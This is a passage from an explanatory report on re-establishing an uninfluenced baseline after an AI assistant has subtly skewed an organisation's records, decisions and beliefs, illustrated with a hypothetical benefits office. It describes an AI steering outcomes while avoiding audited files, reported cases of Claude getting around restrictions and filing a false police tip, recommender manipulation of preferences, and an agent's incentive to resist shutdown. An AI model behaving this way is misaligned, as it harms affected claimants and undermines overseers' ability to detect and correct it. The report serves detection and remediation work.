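# Finding a trustworthy baseline after prolonged, subtle AI influence

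## What is the problem, and why does switching the AI off not solve it?

Many organisations now let AI systems draft their records, summarise their files, recommend decisions and brief the people who make them. If an organisation comes to doubt such a system after months of use, its investigators need a baseline to measure the system's influence against, which is the state that records, decisions or beliefs would have been in without it. If the system wiped a database on Tuesday, Monday's backup can serve as the baseline. Finding one is much harder when the system gradually made slight changes to wording and emphasis across thousands of documents, none of which would have alarmed anyone who read it on its own.

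Switching the AI off ends the influence period, which runs from the AI's first effect on records, decisions or people to the end of its use. It does not undo the effects. The affected documents stay in the files, the rules managers based on them stay in force, and staff still believe what they learned from them. Some of this may be sound, but nobody can tell which parts without something to compare them with, and after several months that material may also have passed through the AI.

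### One claim in a benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office decides 100,000 claims in nine months. An AI assistant summarises each file, recommends an outcome and writes briefings for the staff. The office denied 22% of claims before it introduced the assistant and now denies 30%.

Over the nine months, the office denied 30,000 claims, 8,000 more than it would have at the old rate. That difference measures the assistant's effect only if the same sort of people applied, under the same rules and in the same economy. Even then, it is a net figure. If the assistant tipped 11,000 claims into denial and 3,000 into approval, the rate would rise by the same eight points, but 14,000 claimants would have received a different answer. The rate also doesn't show which answers were right, since the office may have been too lenient before. In this report, "contaminated" therefore describes any record,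 decision or belief that the AI's output may have changed, whether or not the change did harm.

For example, a former warehouse worker applies for disability support and encloses a doctor's letter saying the applicant can stand for ten minutes at a time and, on bad days, not at all. In the assistant's summary, this becomes "reports some difficulty with prolonged standing". The phrase isn't false, but it leaves out how severe the problem is and that a doctor vouched for it. The assistant recommends denial. The caseworker, who has forty files to get through that day, reads the summary but not the letter and denies the claim. The decision notice repeats the phrase, so it now appears in two documents, one of them signed by a human.

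In the fourth month, a manager asks the assistant why so many claims for back and joint complaints fail. The assistant searches its own summaries and writes in a briefing that such claims usually lack evidence of severe limitation. This is true of the summaries, but not necessarily of the claims themselves. The manager has some reason to believe the briefing and issues a policy memo requiring a second medical report for every claim of this kind. The office then turns away people who cannot afford a second report, and local doctors who hear about the memo start to write their letters differently. By the eighth month, the memo can change the contents of a claim before the assistant processes it.

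The influence is now in records (the summary, the notice), decisions (the denial, and the later ones under the memo) and beliefs (what the manager, and soon everyone else in the office, thinks a typical back complaint looks like). Each affects the others. The summaries shaped the manager's belief, the belief became a rule for decisions, and the decisions went into the archive, where caseworkers look for precedents. More directly, a caseworker who has watched three claims in ten fail for most of a year will come to see that as normal, and may write notes in the assistant's phrases without noticing.

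Suppose the office switches the AI off at the end of the ninth month. The memo and the precedents are still in force. The warehouse worker took the denial for an expert judgement and never appealed, so there is no appeal document for an investigator to find.

### Feedback loops

A feedback loop is a process in which a system's outputs change the data it later receives. The office has at least one. The assistant's summaries led to the memo, the memo changed the doctors' letters, and the letters went back into the assistant. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) classifies the loops in automated decision-making using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of interacting systems that change over time, and concludes that they can perpetuate a bias, reinforce it or even reduce it. In the office, a run of successful appeals might make caseworkers warier of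 the assistant's recommendations and bring the denial rate back down. Investigators who measure the influence in the first month therefore cannot multiply it by nine to estimate the total, or even be sure that the influence later ran in the same direction.

The loop also doesn't depend on anyone retraining the AI. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026), a conceptual study of how machine-written language enters social practice, distinguishes a social loop from a technical one. In the social loop, people take up AI text, keep it, and then write and judge under its influence. In the technical loop, developers train later models on the result. Repeated training of this kind can, at worst, lead to model collapse, in which models lose variety and accuracy. The social loop can run without the technical one. There is some evidence that it affects even unassisted language. The paper cites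 a study in which people adopted a chatbot's word choices after brief exposure to them, and in which words typical of chatbots had become more frequent in unscripted speech.

In their model, generated text changes something only if somebody takes it up and it persists. A summary has no effect if the caseworker ignores it, and little effect if the caseworker uses it once and throws it away. This is why the memo did so much more damage than any single summary. When an institution writes a phrase into a template or a rule, the phrase lasts, and even a little uptake then has a large effect.

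Small amounts also add up. If a modest share of what circulates each week comes from the same machine-made stock and stays, the whole drifts towards that stock. Suppose that in the invented office, the assistant's versions replace 3% of the remaining old stock phrases each week, and nobody changes them back. After 39 weeks, they will have replaced 1 − 0.97³⁹, or about 70%, of the original phrases. A supervisor comparing one week's files with the previous week's would hardly see a difference at any point.

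Liapis and Panagopoulos define the change attributable to the machine as the difference between the language actually in circulation and the language that would have circulated if nobody had taken up any machine text. The second term is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if one stated thing, here the AI's influence, had been different. It includes the ordinary change that nine months would have brought anyway, so last year's files are not automatically the right baseline. Where the assistant recommended exactly what the caseworker would have decided unaided, even a perfect comparison shows no difference. Only provenance, the recorded origin and history of an item, can then show that the AI had a part in the decision. Such a decision may be correct and still be useless as evidence of how staff decide on their own.

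### Error, bias and steering

Even if the investigators establish that the summaries pushed claims towards denial, they still will not know why, and where they should look next depends largely on the cause.

The cause may be accidental error. For example, the assistant may lose the third page of long scans or misread a common medical abbreviation. Some errors occur at random across the files, while others are linked to a feature of the documents, such as poor scan quality. The cause may also be an unintended bias. The developers may have tuned the assistant on ten years of old decisions in which staff had distrusted letters from small rural clinics, so that its recommendations reproduce the distrust. Or someone may have wanted the denials. A contractor whose fee depends on savings, for example, could have edited the assistant's standing instructions.

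Deliberate steering can also come from the system itself. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes between a model that carries out a harmful request and one that pursues its own aim against the user's instructions. Its researchers use simulations to examine behaviour such as altering records, mislabelling a transcript and steering a human coworker. These simulations are designed to elicit such behaviour, so they show that it is possible but provide little evidence of how often it would occur in a real office.

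All of these can look alike from the outside. A softened summary of a badly scanned letter from a rural clinic is consistent with every one of them. One can also turn into another. If the contractor notices the scanning fault, likes the savings and keeps quiet, the error is no longer an honest one, but the files look the same as before.

Unlike a scanning fault, deliberate influence may avoid the files that people check. A scanning fault is as frequent in the files that auditors read as in comparable unread files. If it distorts 5% of all summaries, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten distorted ones, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in 25,000. But suppose the office's quality team re-reads only large claims and claims from people with lawyers. The contractor knows this, and a capable model with the audit manual among its files might know it too. Either could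 leave those claims alone and distort small ones from people without lawyers. The team could then re-read every file on its list and find nothing, but that result would be evidence only about the files on the list.

While the cause is unknown, investigators do better to plan for steering. They need cases from areas that nobody used to inspect, chosen in a way that neither the system nor anyone controlling it could have predicted. This search will also find a scanning fault, whereas one designed for scanning faults may well miss steering by a contractor. It costs more, and it risks false alarms because people who expect an opponent tend to mistake noise for a plan.

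Real incidents do not always fit the three causes neatly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers cases in which Claude, among other things, submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have and got around restrictions on data. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company attributed most of this to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. An office assistant with that tendency, unable to open a locked medical file, might fill the required field from an old one. This would be more deliberate than a slip, but it would not be an attempt to steer the decision.

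### Why it comes to light late

One of those incidents also suggests how long a false record can go unnoticed. In July 2026, during a test, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic did not find the tip until September 28, ten weeks later, because its review of old tests left the scenarios it considered "lower-risk" until last, according to the news site Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It took another nine days to tell the police, who had known nothing of the tip until then, Fortune reported. They then found it in their tip records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police called the delay "unacceptable", while Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases in its report as minimal.

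The tip was one crude fabrication, not months of subtle influence, and it was easier to investigate in one respect because the company had a transcript of what its model had done. An office whose assistant slants true statements may have no such log, and there is no falsehood to search for. The tip also illustrates how little one can learn from a record about what caused it. According to Novaknown, Anthropic explained that Claude appeared to be producing example content for its task, but the text in the police records was written in the first person, as a witness would write.

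The order of the search contributed to the delay, and gaps in coverage can do the same. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's first scan of its transcripts missed a whole set of them. Staff found the set in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator, and it contained an incident from January. Subtle influence mostly happens where people don't expect trouble, so they don't look there first.

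Other factors also delay discovery of the problem in the benefits office. A supervisor who reviews a denial compares it with the file, but the file opens with the assistant's summary, so the two agree because they share a source. If the denial rate rose, it rose too gradually to stand out from one month to the next. The reviewers' own standards also shift as what has become familiar comes to seem appropriate, which Liapis and Panagopoulos call normative feedback. After nine months of mild summaries, a caseworker who quotes the doctor's letter in full may strike colleagues as exaggerating.

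Little research directly addresses how to rebuild a baseline after this kind of influence. Liapis and Panagopoulos define the quantity that investigators would want, but for language rather than decisions, and their conceptual paper gives no procedure that an office could apply to its files. Most of the available methods are therefore borrowed from archivists and data engineers who trace where an item came from, security teams who repair a system after a break-in, auditors, statisticians who estimate the effects of policies, psychologists, and researchers who study models trained on their own output. These methods often fit poorly. A security team can usually treat an intruder's actions as illegitimate, but the benefits office chose to use its assistant and had caseworkers sign the results. An auditor checks decisions against source documents, but here the memo had changed the doctors' letters.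 Most experiments on how AI-assisted writing shifts attitudes covered single sessions or limited samples, while the caseworkers were exposed for nine months.

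## What does "uninfluenced" mean?

Investigators at the benefits office cannot count the denials the assistant caused until they choose a baseline for comparison. At least four baselines are reasonable, and each can give a different denial rate.

### Four baselines for one office

The prior-state baseline is the office as it was the day before the assistant arrived, when it denied 22% of claims. Investigators can look this baseline up because it really existed, whereas they have to estimate or judge the other three. An office that wants its old letter templates and policy manual back needs this baseline. But it doesn't account for later changes that have nothing to do with the assistant. If a factory closed in the second month and many of its workers applied with weak claims, the office might have denied more than 22% even without the assistant.

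The no-AI baseline is what would have happened over the same nine months, including the factory closure, with only the assistant removed. If the office would have denied 25% instead of the actual 30%, the assistant's net effect was five percentage points. But "without the assistant" could mean that the office never bought the system, or that it bought the system and never switched it on. If the office let ten caseworkers go when it bought the system, it would still employ them in the first case, but would have a backlog and tired staff in the second.

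The sound-AI baseline assumes an assistant that does the same job at the same speed but doesn't soften the medical evidence. Its accurate summaries would also have shown caseworkers some undeclared earnings that they miss when they skim a file, so the rate might be 26%. This is the baseline for judging fault, because the office chose to use an assistant and accepted the ordinary consequences. Its complaint against the contractor therefore concerns only the distortion. But every summary leaves something out, so somebody has to specify what an undistorted one would have contained.

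The evidence baseline is the outcome that the law and the evidence support, regardless of who decided. Suppose that is 23%. Claimants probably care most about this baseline, but the assistant's influence can still affect it. Some doctors changed their letters after the memo. And if investigators accept the memo's requirement for a second medical report as one of the rules, they will find that the office was right to deny every claim without one.

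| Baseline | What it is for | Denial rate (invented) | Actual denials in excess of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior state | Restoration | 22% | 8,000 |
| No AI | Effect | 25% | 5,000 |
| Sound AI | Fault | 26% | 4,000 |
| Evidence | Correctness | 23% | 7,000 |

The baselines can also disagree about a single claim. A delivery driver applied with back pain, and a bank statement on page 31 of the file showed earnings above the legal limit. Without the assistant, the caseworker would have missed page 31 and approved the claim. With it, the caseworker read a softened summary and denied the claim for lack of severe limitation. The assistant's distortion caused the denial, but the denial was correct because of the earnings, which nobody at the office had noticed. If the office reversed every denial the assistant caused, it would pay the driver by mistake.

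### Working out a single counterfactual

The no-AI and sound-AI baselines are counterfactuals, so investigators have to change one factor and hold the others constant. This is difficult for past decisions because nobody recorded all the factors.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, divides the task into three steps. The first is to infer the background conditions from what actually happened (abduction), the second is to change the one cause (action), and the third is to work out what follows (prediction). These steps require a structural causal model. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes such a model as having a diagram of which variables depend on which, a function for each dependence, and background variables that stand for everything else. Intervening on a variable means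 replacing its function with a fixed value and leaving the other functions unchanged.

Suppose severity can be rated from 0 to 10. The doctor's letter about the former warehouse worker describes an 8, but the summary reads like a 4. The caseworker denies any claim that appears to fall below a personal, unwritten threshold, which depends on training, workload and mood.

1. *Infer the background.* The caseworker denied a 4, so the threshold was above 4. The same afternoon, the caseworker approved another claim that read like a 6, so the threshold was no higher than 6, provided it didn't move in between.
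2. *Change the one cause.* Set the summary to 8 and leave the caseworker, the day and the queue as they were.
3. *Predict forward.* An 8 clears any threshold between 4 and 6, so the caseworker would have approved the claim.

The first step makes this different from a forecast. A forecast of the decision on a new claim would use the thresholds of the whole staff, including the strictest. Here we already know something about this caseworker on this afternoon from the actual decisions.

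If the letter had described a 5, investigators could not get an answer from the model, because the threshold could be above or below 5. They could then offer only a probability, which would depend on how they assumed thresholds were distributed between 4 and 6.

Investigators must also be careful about what they hold constant. By the eighth month, a doctor who has heard of the memo may write a different letter about the same back problem. If investigators correct the summary but keep the letter, they remove only part of the assistant's influence. To remove all of it, they have to hold the patient's condition constant and work out what the doctor would have written if they hadn't heard of the memo. This second counterfactual also depends on conditions that nobody recorded.

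### Why an average needs weaker assumptions

*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) cites a well-known experiment in which science faculty assessed identical résumés for a post as laboratory manager, some under the name John and some under Jennifer. They favoured John. Each of them saw only one version, so the experiment revealed a bias on average but could not show which of them would have judged differently under the other name. Estimating the average requires only that the two groups be comparable, which random assignment ensures, apart from chance. It does not require a model of how any one person decides.

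A holdout group, meaning cases deliberately kept away from the AI, could give the office an average of this kind. Suppose it showed beyond doubt that the office denies 30% of claims with the assistant and 25% without it. Because the difference is a net figure, the assistant may have caused as few as 5,000 of the 30,000 denials, if it never turned a denial into an approval. It may also have caused all 30,000, if it led the office to approve all 25,000 claims that it would otherwise have denied. Nobody would believe the upper figure, but the averages can't rule it out. A larger holdout group wouldn't help, because the office still wouldn't decide any claim both with and without the assistant.

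Narrowing the range requires an assumption about individual claims, such as that the assistant never helped anyone get a claim approved. That assumption would be false if even one summary exaggerated a weak claim and got it approved.

### The but-for test

Courts have to answer the individual question anyway. Under the but-for standard in the law of damages, a wrong caused a loss only if the loss would not have happened without it. Compensation aims to put the injured person where they would have been without the wrong. In the English case Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital, a casualty doctor declined to see a man who had drunk tea containing arsenic, and the man died some hours later. The court found negligence, but the claim failed because he would have died even with prompt treatment.

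The test removes only the wrongful part of the defendant's conduct. A speeding driver's journey is compared with the same journey at a lawful speed, rather than with no journey at all. For the benefits office, the legal baseline is therefore usually the sound-AI baseline, unless using an assistant at all was unlawful.

Civil courts in common-law countries generally ask whether causation is more likely than not, which is hard to show for one claimant from an average. In the invented figures, the distortion accounts for 4,000 of 30,000 denials, assuming it never helped a claim. Each claimant who can show only that average has about a 13% chance of being one of the 4,000, so all of them lose, including the 4,000 who are right. The warehouse worker has a stronger case because the letter, the summary and the caseworker's other decisions that afternoon are all evidence about that one claim.

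The test also fails when either of two causes would be enough on its own. From the fifth month, a claim could fail both because its summary was softened and because it lacked a second report. If only one of these causes were removed, the claim would still fail, so under a strict but-for test neither caused the denial. Courts relax the test in some such cases. Investigators can solve the problem more easily here by removing both causes together, since both trace back to the assistant.

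### "Doing nothing" as a baseline in AI safety research

AI safety researchers faced the same choice when designing agents. They wanted to penalise an agent for disturbing its environment in ways its task did not require, so they needed a baseline state to measure the disturbance against. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2018) compared three such states in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares.

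The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. It fails when the world changes by itself. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Under two of the three deviation measures the researchers tried, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the person eating it would have been a departure from the starting state. They call this interference. An office that restored every file to last year's version would similarly erase a claimant's more recent report of a new illness.

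The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. In the test of this baseline, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. With several of the measures of deviation, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which the researchers call offsetting. Investigators would do the same if they treated the no-AI state as a goal and reinstated the errors the assistant had prevented.

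The stepwise-inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its last action. The agent is penalized for each change only once, so it has no reason to undo its work. However, this baseline includes the delayed effects of earlier actions. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the broken vase is part of the baseline by the time it lands. The usual fix is to simulate the future with and without each action and compare the results.

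In 2018 the stepwise version was among the best performers. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) recommended running the baseline from the beginning instead. In its example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will then knock over a vase in the house. Forward simulation penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the breakage is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

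In the office case, suppose investigators ask what would have happened each month if the assistant had been idle for that month alone. The memo was written in the fourth month, so the baseline includes it from the fifth month on, and the denials it produced never count as the assistant's doing. Adding up the nine monthly effects would leave out what was probably the worst of the damage, so the comparison has to start from the assistant's first day.

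Starting there brings offsetting back. To address this, Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), proposed in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that the agent be rewarded only while its task stays done, so that it loses the reward if it puts the vase back. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, replied that some tasks have no finished state and that an agent rewarded for as long as its task stays done has a reason to resist shutdown. They consider the problem unsolved. In the discussion under her post, Krakovna also stressed that the baseline shows what happens by default, not what should happen. The no-AI baseline and the evidence baseline differ in this way, and a rescued vase deviates only from the no-AI baseline.

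Doing nothing can also be a poor default. For a car on a winding road, it means a crash, as Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018, and an agent compared against a crash isn't penalised for spilling coffee. Lindner and colleagues extend the point to any task that needs continuous control. They also note that an agent's mere presence can change its surroundings, so an idle agent is not the same as one that was never deployed. In the benefits office, the difference is the ten caseworkers who have left. If investigators imagine the assistant falling silent in the sixth month with nobody to replace it, they get a pile of unanswered claims, and almost any assistant looks good by comparison.

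Small changes can also make two histories diverge in ways that don't matter. Without the assistant, a given claim might have reached another desk on another day. Lindner and colleagues discuss comparing only coarse features of the world, which helps somewhat because a denial rate, for instance, varies less than the outcome of a single claim.

For a single event, Krakovna and colleagues would rather hold chance constant. If a visitor knocks over a vase in one run out of ten, they want to compare the agent with the run that was going to happen rather than with the average of all ten. In a simulator, one can do this by reusing the same random numbers. They say it is unclear how to do it outside a simulator. There, as with the caseworker's threshold, someone has to infer the conditions from the traces they left.

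### "Natural" changes in what people want

There is no saved copy of a person's earlier preferences and beliefs. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) needed a baseline for users whose tastes change while software selects what they see. They argue that a user's initial tastes would be a crude baseline, since people change anyway. Their ideal is how a user's preferences would develop if the user could access and take in all content and had full control over the process. No such user exists, so in practice they define a "natural" shift as the one that occurs under a recommender that picks at random.

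The researchers tested the idea on simulated users. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 when its choices were judged by the tastes its users ended up with, but −1.09 when they were judged by the users' natural preferences, meaning the tastes they would have had under random recommendations. A second recommender, trained with a penalty for moving users away from their initial and natural preferences, scored 5.28 on the first measure and 4.57 on the second. The researchers acknowledge that real people may behave differently.

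A random selection still influences people. In another simulation, Farquhar and colleagues assumed that people grow more interested in whatever they see, and even a completely random recommender changed their preferences. But random selection does remove the steering. For the manager who wrote the memo, the equivalent would be a random stack of complete files. The belief the manager would have formed from those files is a fair, though imperfect, stand-in for the uninfluenced belief about back complaints.

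Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find the reasoning promising but the execution lacking. They argue that some users welcome the changes a recommender causes, and that causal analysis can't distinguish these changes from manipulation without knowledge of people's preferences about their own preferences. For example, a caseworker who learned from the assistant to check for a form everyone used to overlook would presumably want to keep the habit.

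The later *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) keeps the comparison but uses it only to establish whether influence occurred, leaving open whether it was bad. Carroll, Foote and colleagues say that a system influences a person if the likely course of that person's preferences differs from the course they would have taken had the system done nothing. They consider this natural course an inadequate goal for AI systems, because it rules out helping people to improve on it and can still permit unwanted influence. They also concede that "doing nothing" is hard to pin down in practice.

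### Is the uninfluenced state a fiction?

One might object that an uninfluenced baseline never existed. Before the assistant, caseworkers picked up their views from older colleagues, supervisors' targets and the newspapers, and some of those views were worse than the assistant's. Ji (2026) takes a related argument further in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, arguing that AI systems help determine which futures people see as realistic or worth attempting, so people do not come to them with finished aims that the system then distorts. If the warehouse worker reads the denial, decides the pain can't be so bad and retrains for a desk job, it is hard to say which plans an investigator should treat as the worker's own.

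The objection defeats the idea of a mind free of all influence, but none of the four baselines requires such a mind. A drug trial can measure what a drug does to patients who also eat, sleep and take other medicines. Similarly, the no-AI baseline removes the AI's influence and leaves the colleagues, targets and newspapers unchanged. Ji's own proposal seems to depend on this sort of comparison. It includes "counterfactual reparation", which means acknowledging and repairing the alternatives that an AI-mediated decision closed off, and one can hardly do that without some idea of what those alternatives were.

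Investigators may want to isolate part of the influence, such as the effect of the summaries on caseworkers without the effect that ran through the memo. Farquhar and colleagues define such path-specific effects by letting a change act only through chosen causal paths while everything else takes its default value. They report that beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot in general identify the effects they study. Identifying them takes further assumptions, which are easier to justify in a simulation than in an office. Removing the assistant entirely, or from only some offices, is safer than trying to separate its effects afterwards. Even replay, in which investigators rerun a process from a clean earlier state without the suspect input, requires deciding which effects to remove.

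The objection is harder to answer for people who have never worked without the assistant. A caseworker hired in the second month has no earlier view of back complaints to return to. Investigators can try to estimate what that caseworker would have learned from colleagues and old files instead, but those sources may have reflected the office's old distrust of letters from rural clinics.

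## Which records can still be trusted, and from what date?

Investigators need evidence free of the assistant's influence to estimate any of the four baselines. Ideally they would use trusted records, meaning records that the AI demonstrably could not have written, altered or selected. Selection is easy to overlook. If the assistant's search tool retrieves fifty authentic letters from doctors, they may still not resemble the ones it left in the archive.

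The quickest way to find trusted records is to pick a cut-off date and accept everything older. One government department has applied such a date to all its policy documents.

### The Home Affairs review

In early April 2026, South Africa's cabinet approved a white paper on citizenship and immigration whose reference list contained apparent AI fabrications. The news site News24 found them in 102 of the 148 references, according to Briefly News. In *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, the Department of Home Affairs announced that it was suspending two senior officials and had withdrawn the list. It had also appointed two law firms, one to handle the disciplinary process and the other to review every policy document the department had produced since November 30, 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that day, as the technology news site TechCentral pointed out. The department does not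 appear to have published the review's findings, so outsiders can't tell how many other documents have the same fault or whether that date was a good starting point for the review.

The department said it chose the date because the first large language model became available to the public that day. OpenAI had actually released GPT-2 in 2019 and opened access to GPT-3 in 2021, but few officials would have drafted policy with either. The date is reasonable as the earliest date for casual use by staff.

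Sorting documents by date is difficult because the relevant date is when anyone last changed any part of the document, which may be later than the date on the cover. The white paper's text never cites its references, so the department believes that someone generated them and attached them afterwards. A policy from 2021 could have acquired a new annex in 2025 in the same way, and a reviewer who went by the cover date would pass it.

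The department also maintained that the fake references did not materially affect the white paper's policies, which it said came out of wide consultation. No argument in the text refers to a fake source, which supports the department's claim but does not show that people wrote the text without AI.

Days earlier, South Africa's communications department had withdrawn a draft national AI policy because it contained fictitious references. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reported that two officials later acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft without disclosing it. The department's director-general told Parliament that the references came from a Chilean document, which officials had translated from Spanish, but would not confirm that the fictitious ones had come from it. If they had, the day the department's staff first used AI would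 be the wrong cut-off, because contaminated material can also come from outside.

### Too late or too early

The benefits office may need a cut-off earlier than the day the assistant went live. If three caseworkers had tried it out for six weeks before that, and a few others had been pasting files into a chatbot for a year, some of the files from before the launch would be contaminated too.

If investigators set the cut-off too late, they treat contaminated records as clean and usually underestimate the AI's influence. Suppose they date the trouble from the memo in the fourth month and treat the first three months as normal. The office denied 22% of claims before the assistant arrived, 26% in those three months, and 32% in the next six. The investigators would measure a rise of six percentage points, although the rate had risen by ten since before the assistant arrived.

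If the cut-off is too early, investigators throw away good evidence. Suppose the assistant arrived in January 2026 and the investigators copied the Home Affairs date. They would lose three years of mostly sound files, from the period when rules, staff and economic conditions were closest to those of the influence period. An office that sees 40 claims a year for an uncommon illness would lose about 120 of them and might have too few left for a comparison.

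The drawback of choosing an early date therefore depends on what the date is for. Home Affairs used its date to decide which documents to check, so going back too far would only have made extra work for the lawyers. A baseline's date determines which evidence to keep, so every extra year of caution makes the baseline older and leaves less evidence to build it from.

Investigators can avoid part of this trade-off by using two dates. They accept records from before the earliest plausible exposure, treat those from after the launch as contaminated unless proven otherwise, and examine those in between one by one. Statistical signs of AI text can help with that middle group. The dates should also differ by type of record. Caseworkers' notes are suspect from the first private use of a chatbot, scans from the day the assistant began to process them, and doctors' letters from the fourth month, when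 the memo came out, or from whenever a surgery began writing letters with AI. Investigators can then move the cut-off back by six months, and then by a year, to see whether the old denial rate stays near 22%. If it does, the exact date hardly matters.

All of this assumes that the dates on the records are right. Copying an ordinary computer file can reset its date, and anyone with sufficient access, which may include an AI agent, can set the date to whatever they like.

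### Proving that a record is old and unaltered

The simplest protection is a write-once backup, a copy of the office's files that nobody, including an administrator, can change or delete until a set period has passed. It is useful only if the office made it before the contamination began and still has it. If the office keeps backups for 180 days, the oldest one at the end of the ninth month dates from about the end of the third, when the assistant had already been softening summaries for three months.

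A hash chain makes later edits detectable. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. If anyone changes even one letter of the file, the fingerprint changes completely, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint. In a chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so the latest one depends on everything before it.

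A toy version can be worked out by hand. A log records one word for the severity of each claim. An entry's fingerprint is the last two digits of the total you get by adding the word's letters (a = 1, b = 2 and so on) to three times the previous fingerprint. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint counts as 0.

| Entry | Letter total | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. severe | 74 | 3 × 0 + 74 = 74 | 74 |
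| 2. mild | 38 | 3 × 74 + 38 = 260 | 60 |
| 3. moderate | 81 | 3 × 60 + 81 = 261 | 61 |

Months later, someone changes the first entry from "severe" to "mild". The first fingerprint should now be 38, but the log still has 74, so the edit is obvious. If they replace the 74 with 38, the second fingerprint should be 52, but the log still has 60. To hide the edit, they have to recalculate the whole chain, which then ends in 37 instead of 61.

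The log is then consistent, and nobody who has only the log can detect the change. But if the office emailed the number 61 to an outside auditor on the day of the third entry, the auditor can see that something is wrong. The method therefore depends on someone outside holding a fingerprint. If the whole chain stays on a server the contractor controls, it offers little protection against the contractor. The toy function is also far too weak, since any first word whose letters add up to 74 would pass for "severe". Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 256 bits long.

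With 100,000 entries, checking one against the end of a chain can mean recalculating thousands of links. A Merkle tree is faster. The software hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint, the root, is left. To prove that the warehouse worker's letter was in the log, the office supplies the letter and the 17 neighbouring fingerprints on the way up to the root. An investigator who already has the root can recalculate it from these and check that the two match, without seeing anyone else's file.

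The auditor's copy of a fingerprint also helps to date the record, provided the auditor is honest about when it arrived. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, addresses this problem. A document's owner keeps the document private and sends only its fingerprint to a time-stamping service, which returns a signed, dated certificate. Each certificate is linked to the one before it, so a dishonest service would have to fit a backdated certificate between two that different clients already held. Surety, the company Haber and Stornetta later founded, also published fingerprints in the classified pages of The New York Times, because nobody could later recall the printed copies from every library.

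A timestamp gives the latest date at which a document could have been created. Investigators need this to show that a record is older than the AI, but the office must have requested the timestamp before the AI was introduced. Timestamping an old file today proves only that the file exists today.

Few offices will have done so for ordinary letters, so investigators will often depend on copies held by outsiders. The doctor may have kept the letter, the claimant may still have the decision notice, and a tribunal may have the papers from an appeal. If an outsider's copy matches the office's, investigators know that nobody has altered the office's version since the two were separated. However, people who appealed or kept their paperwork are probably not typical of the 30,000 people the office denied.

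Content credentials record where a file came from. Under the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, software that creates or edits a file can attach a signed statement of what it did, including whether it used generative AI. A hash ties the statement to the file. Investigators still have to trust the software and the signer. Credentials are also easy to lose. A retyped paragraph has none, so their absence is not a sign that a human wrote the text.

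On its own, a digital signature is reliable only until someone can break the cryptography behind it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, so an office can't yet tell whether this affects the signatures on its old records. Archivists can protect important records by timestamping them again, along with their signatures, under a newer scheme. If they do this before anyone can forge the old signature, the new timestamp shows that the old signature is genuine.

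### Unaltered records can still be false

None of these techniques makes a record true. Suppose the office's system had hashed, signed and timestamped the summary of the warehouse worker's letter within a second of the assistant writing it. Nine months later, every check would succeed, but "reports some difficulty with prolonged standing" would still be misleading. The checks would prove that the summary existed in those words at that time, which is useful evidence about the assistant but not about the worker's health. The techniques also can't detect what never entered the log. If the scanner dropped the third page of a letter, every check on the first two pages would still succeed.

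So they also need to consider how far each kind of evidence is from the AI. In the benefits office, the ranking might look like this, starting with the most distant.

| Evidence | How the assistant could have affected it | What it is still good for |
|---|---|---|
| Data obtained directly from banks | By influencing which accounts the office asked about | Earnings |
| Claimants' original letters from before the memo | By selecting which ones investigators see | The condition as doctor and claimant described it |
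| Phone recordings | Through the questions caseworkers asked | The claimant's own words |
| Original letters from after the memo | Through what doctors had heard about the memo | The condition, perhaps described to suit the rule |
| AI summaries | The assistant wrote them | What caseworkers read |
| Memos built on summaries | The assistant supplied the premise | The rules caseworkers followed |

The letters from before the memo rank above the phone recordings because a caseworker who has just read "some difficulty" may not ask how many minutes the claimant can stand. The recording has to be the audio itself, since an AI transcript ranks with the summaries. The memo ranks last because it adds the manager's generalisation to whatever was already wrong with the summaries.

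A record made with little or no AI involvement can still be inaccurate or irrelevant. A doctor may exaggerate to help a patient, and a bank statement shows nothing about back pain. The office should also keep the records at the bottom of the table. The summaries are poor evidence of anyone's health, but comparing them with the original letters is the best way to find out what the assistant changed.

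### What organisations have to keep

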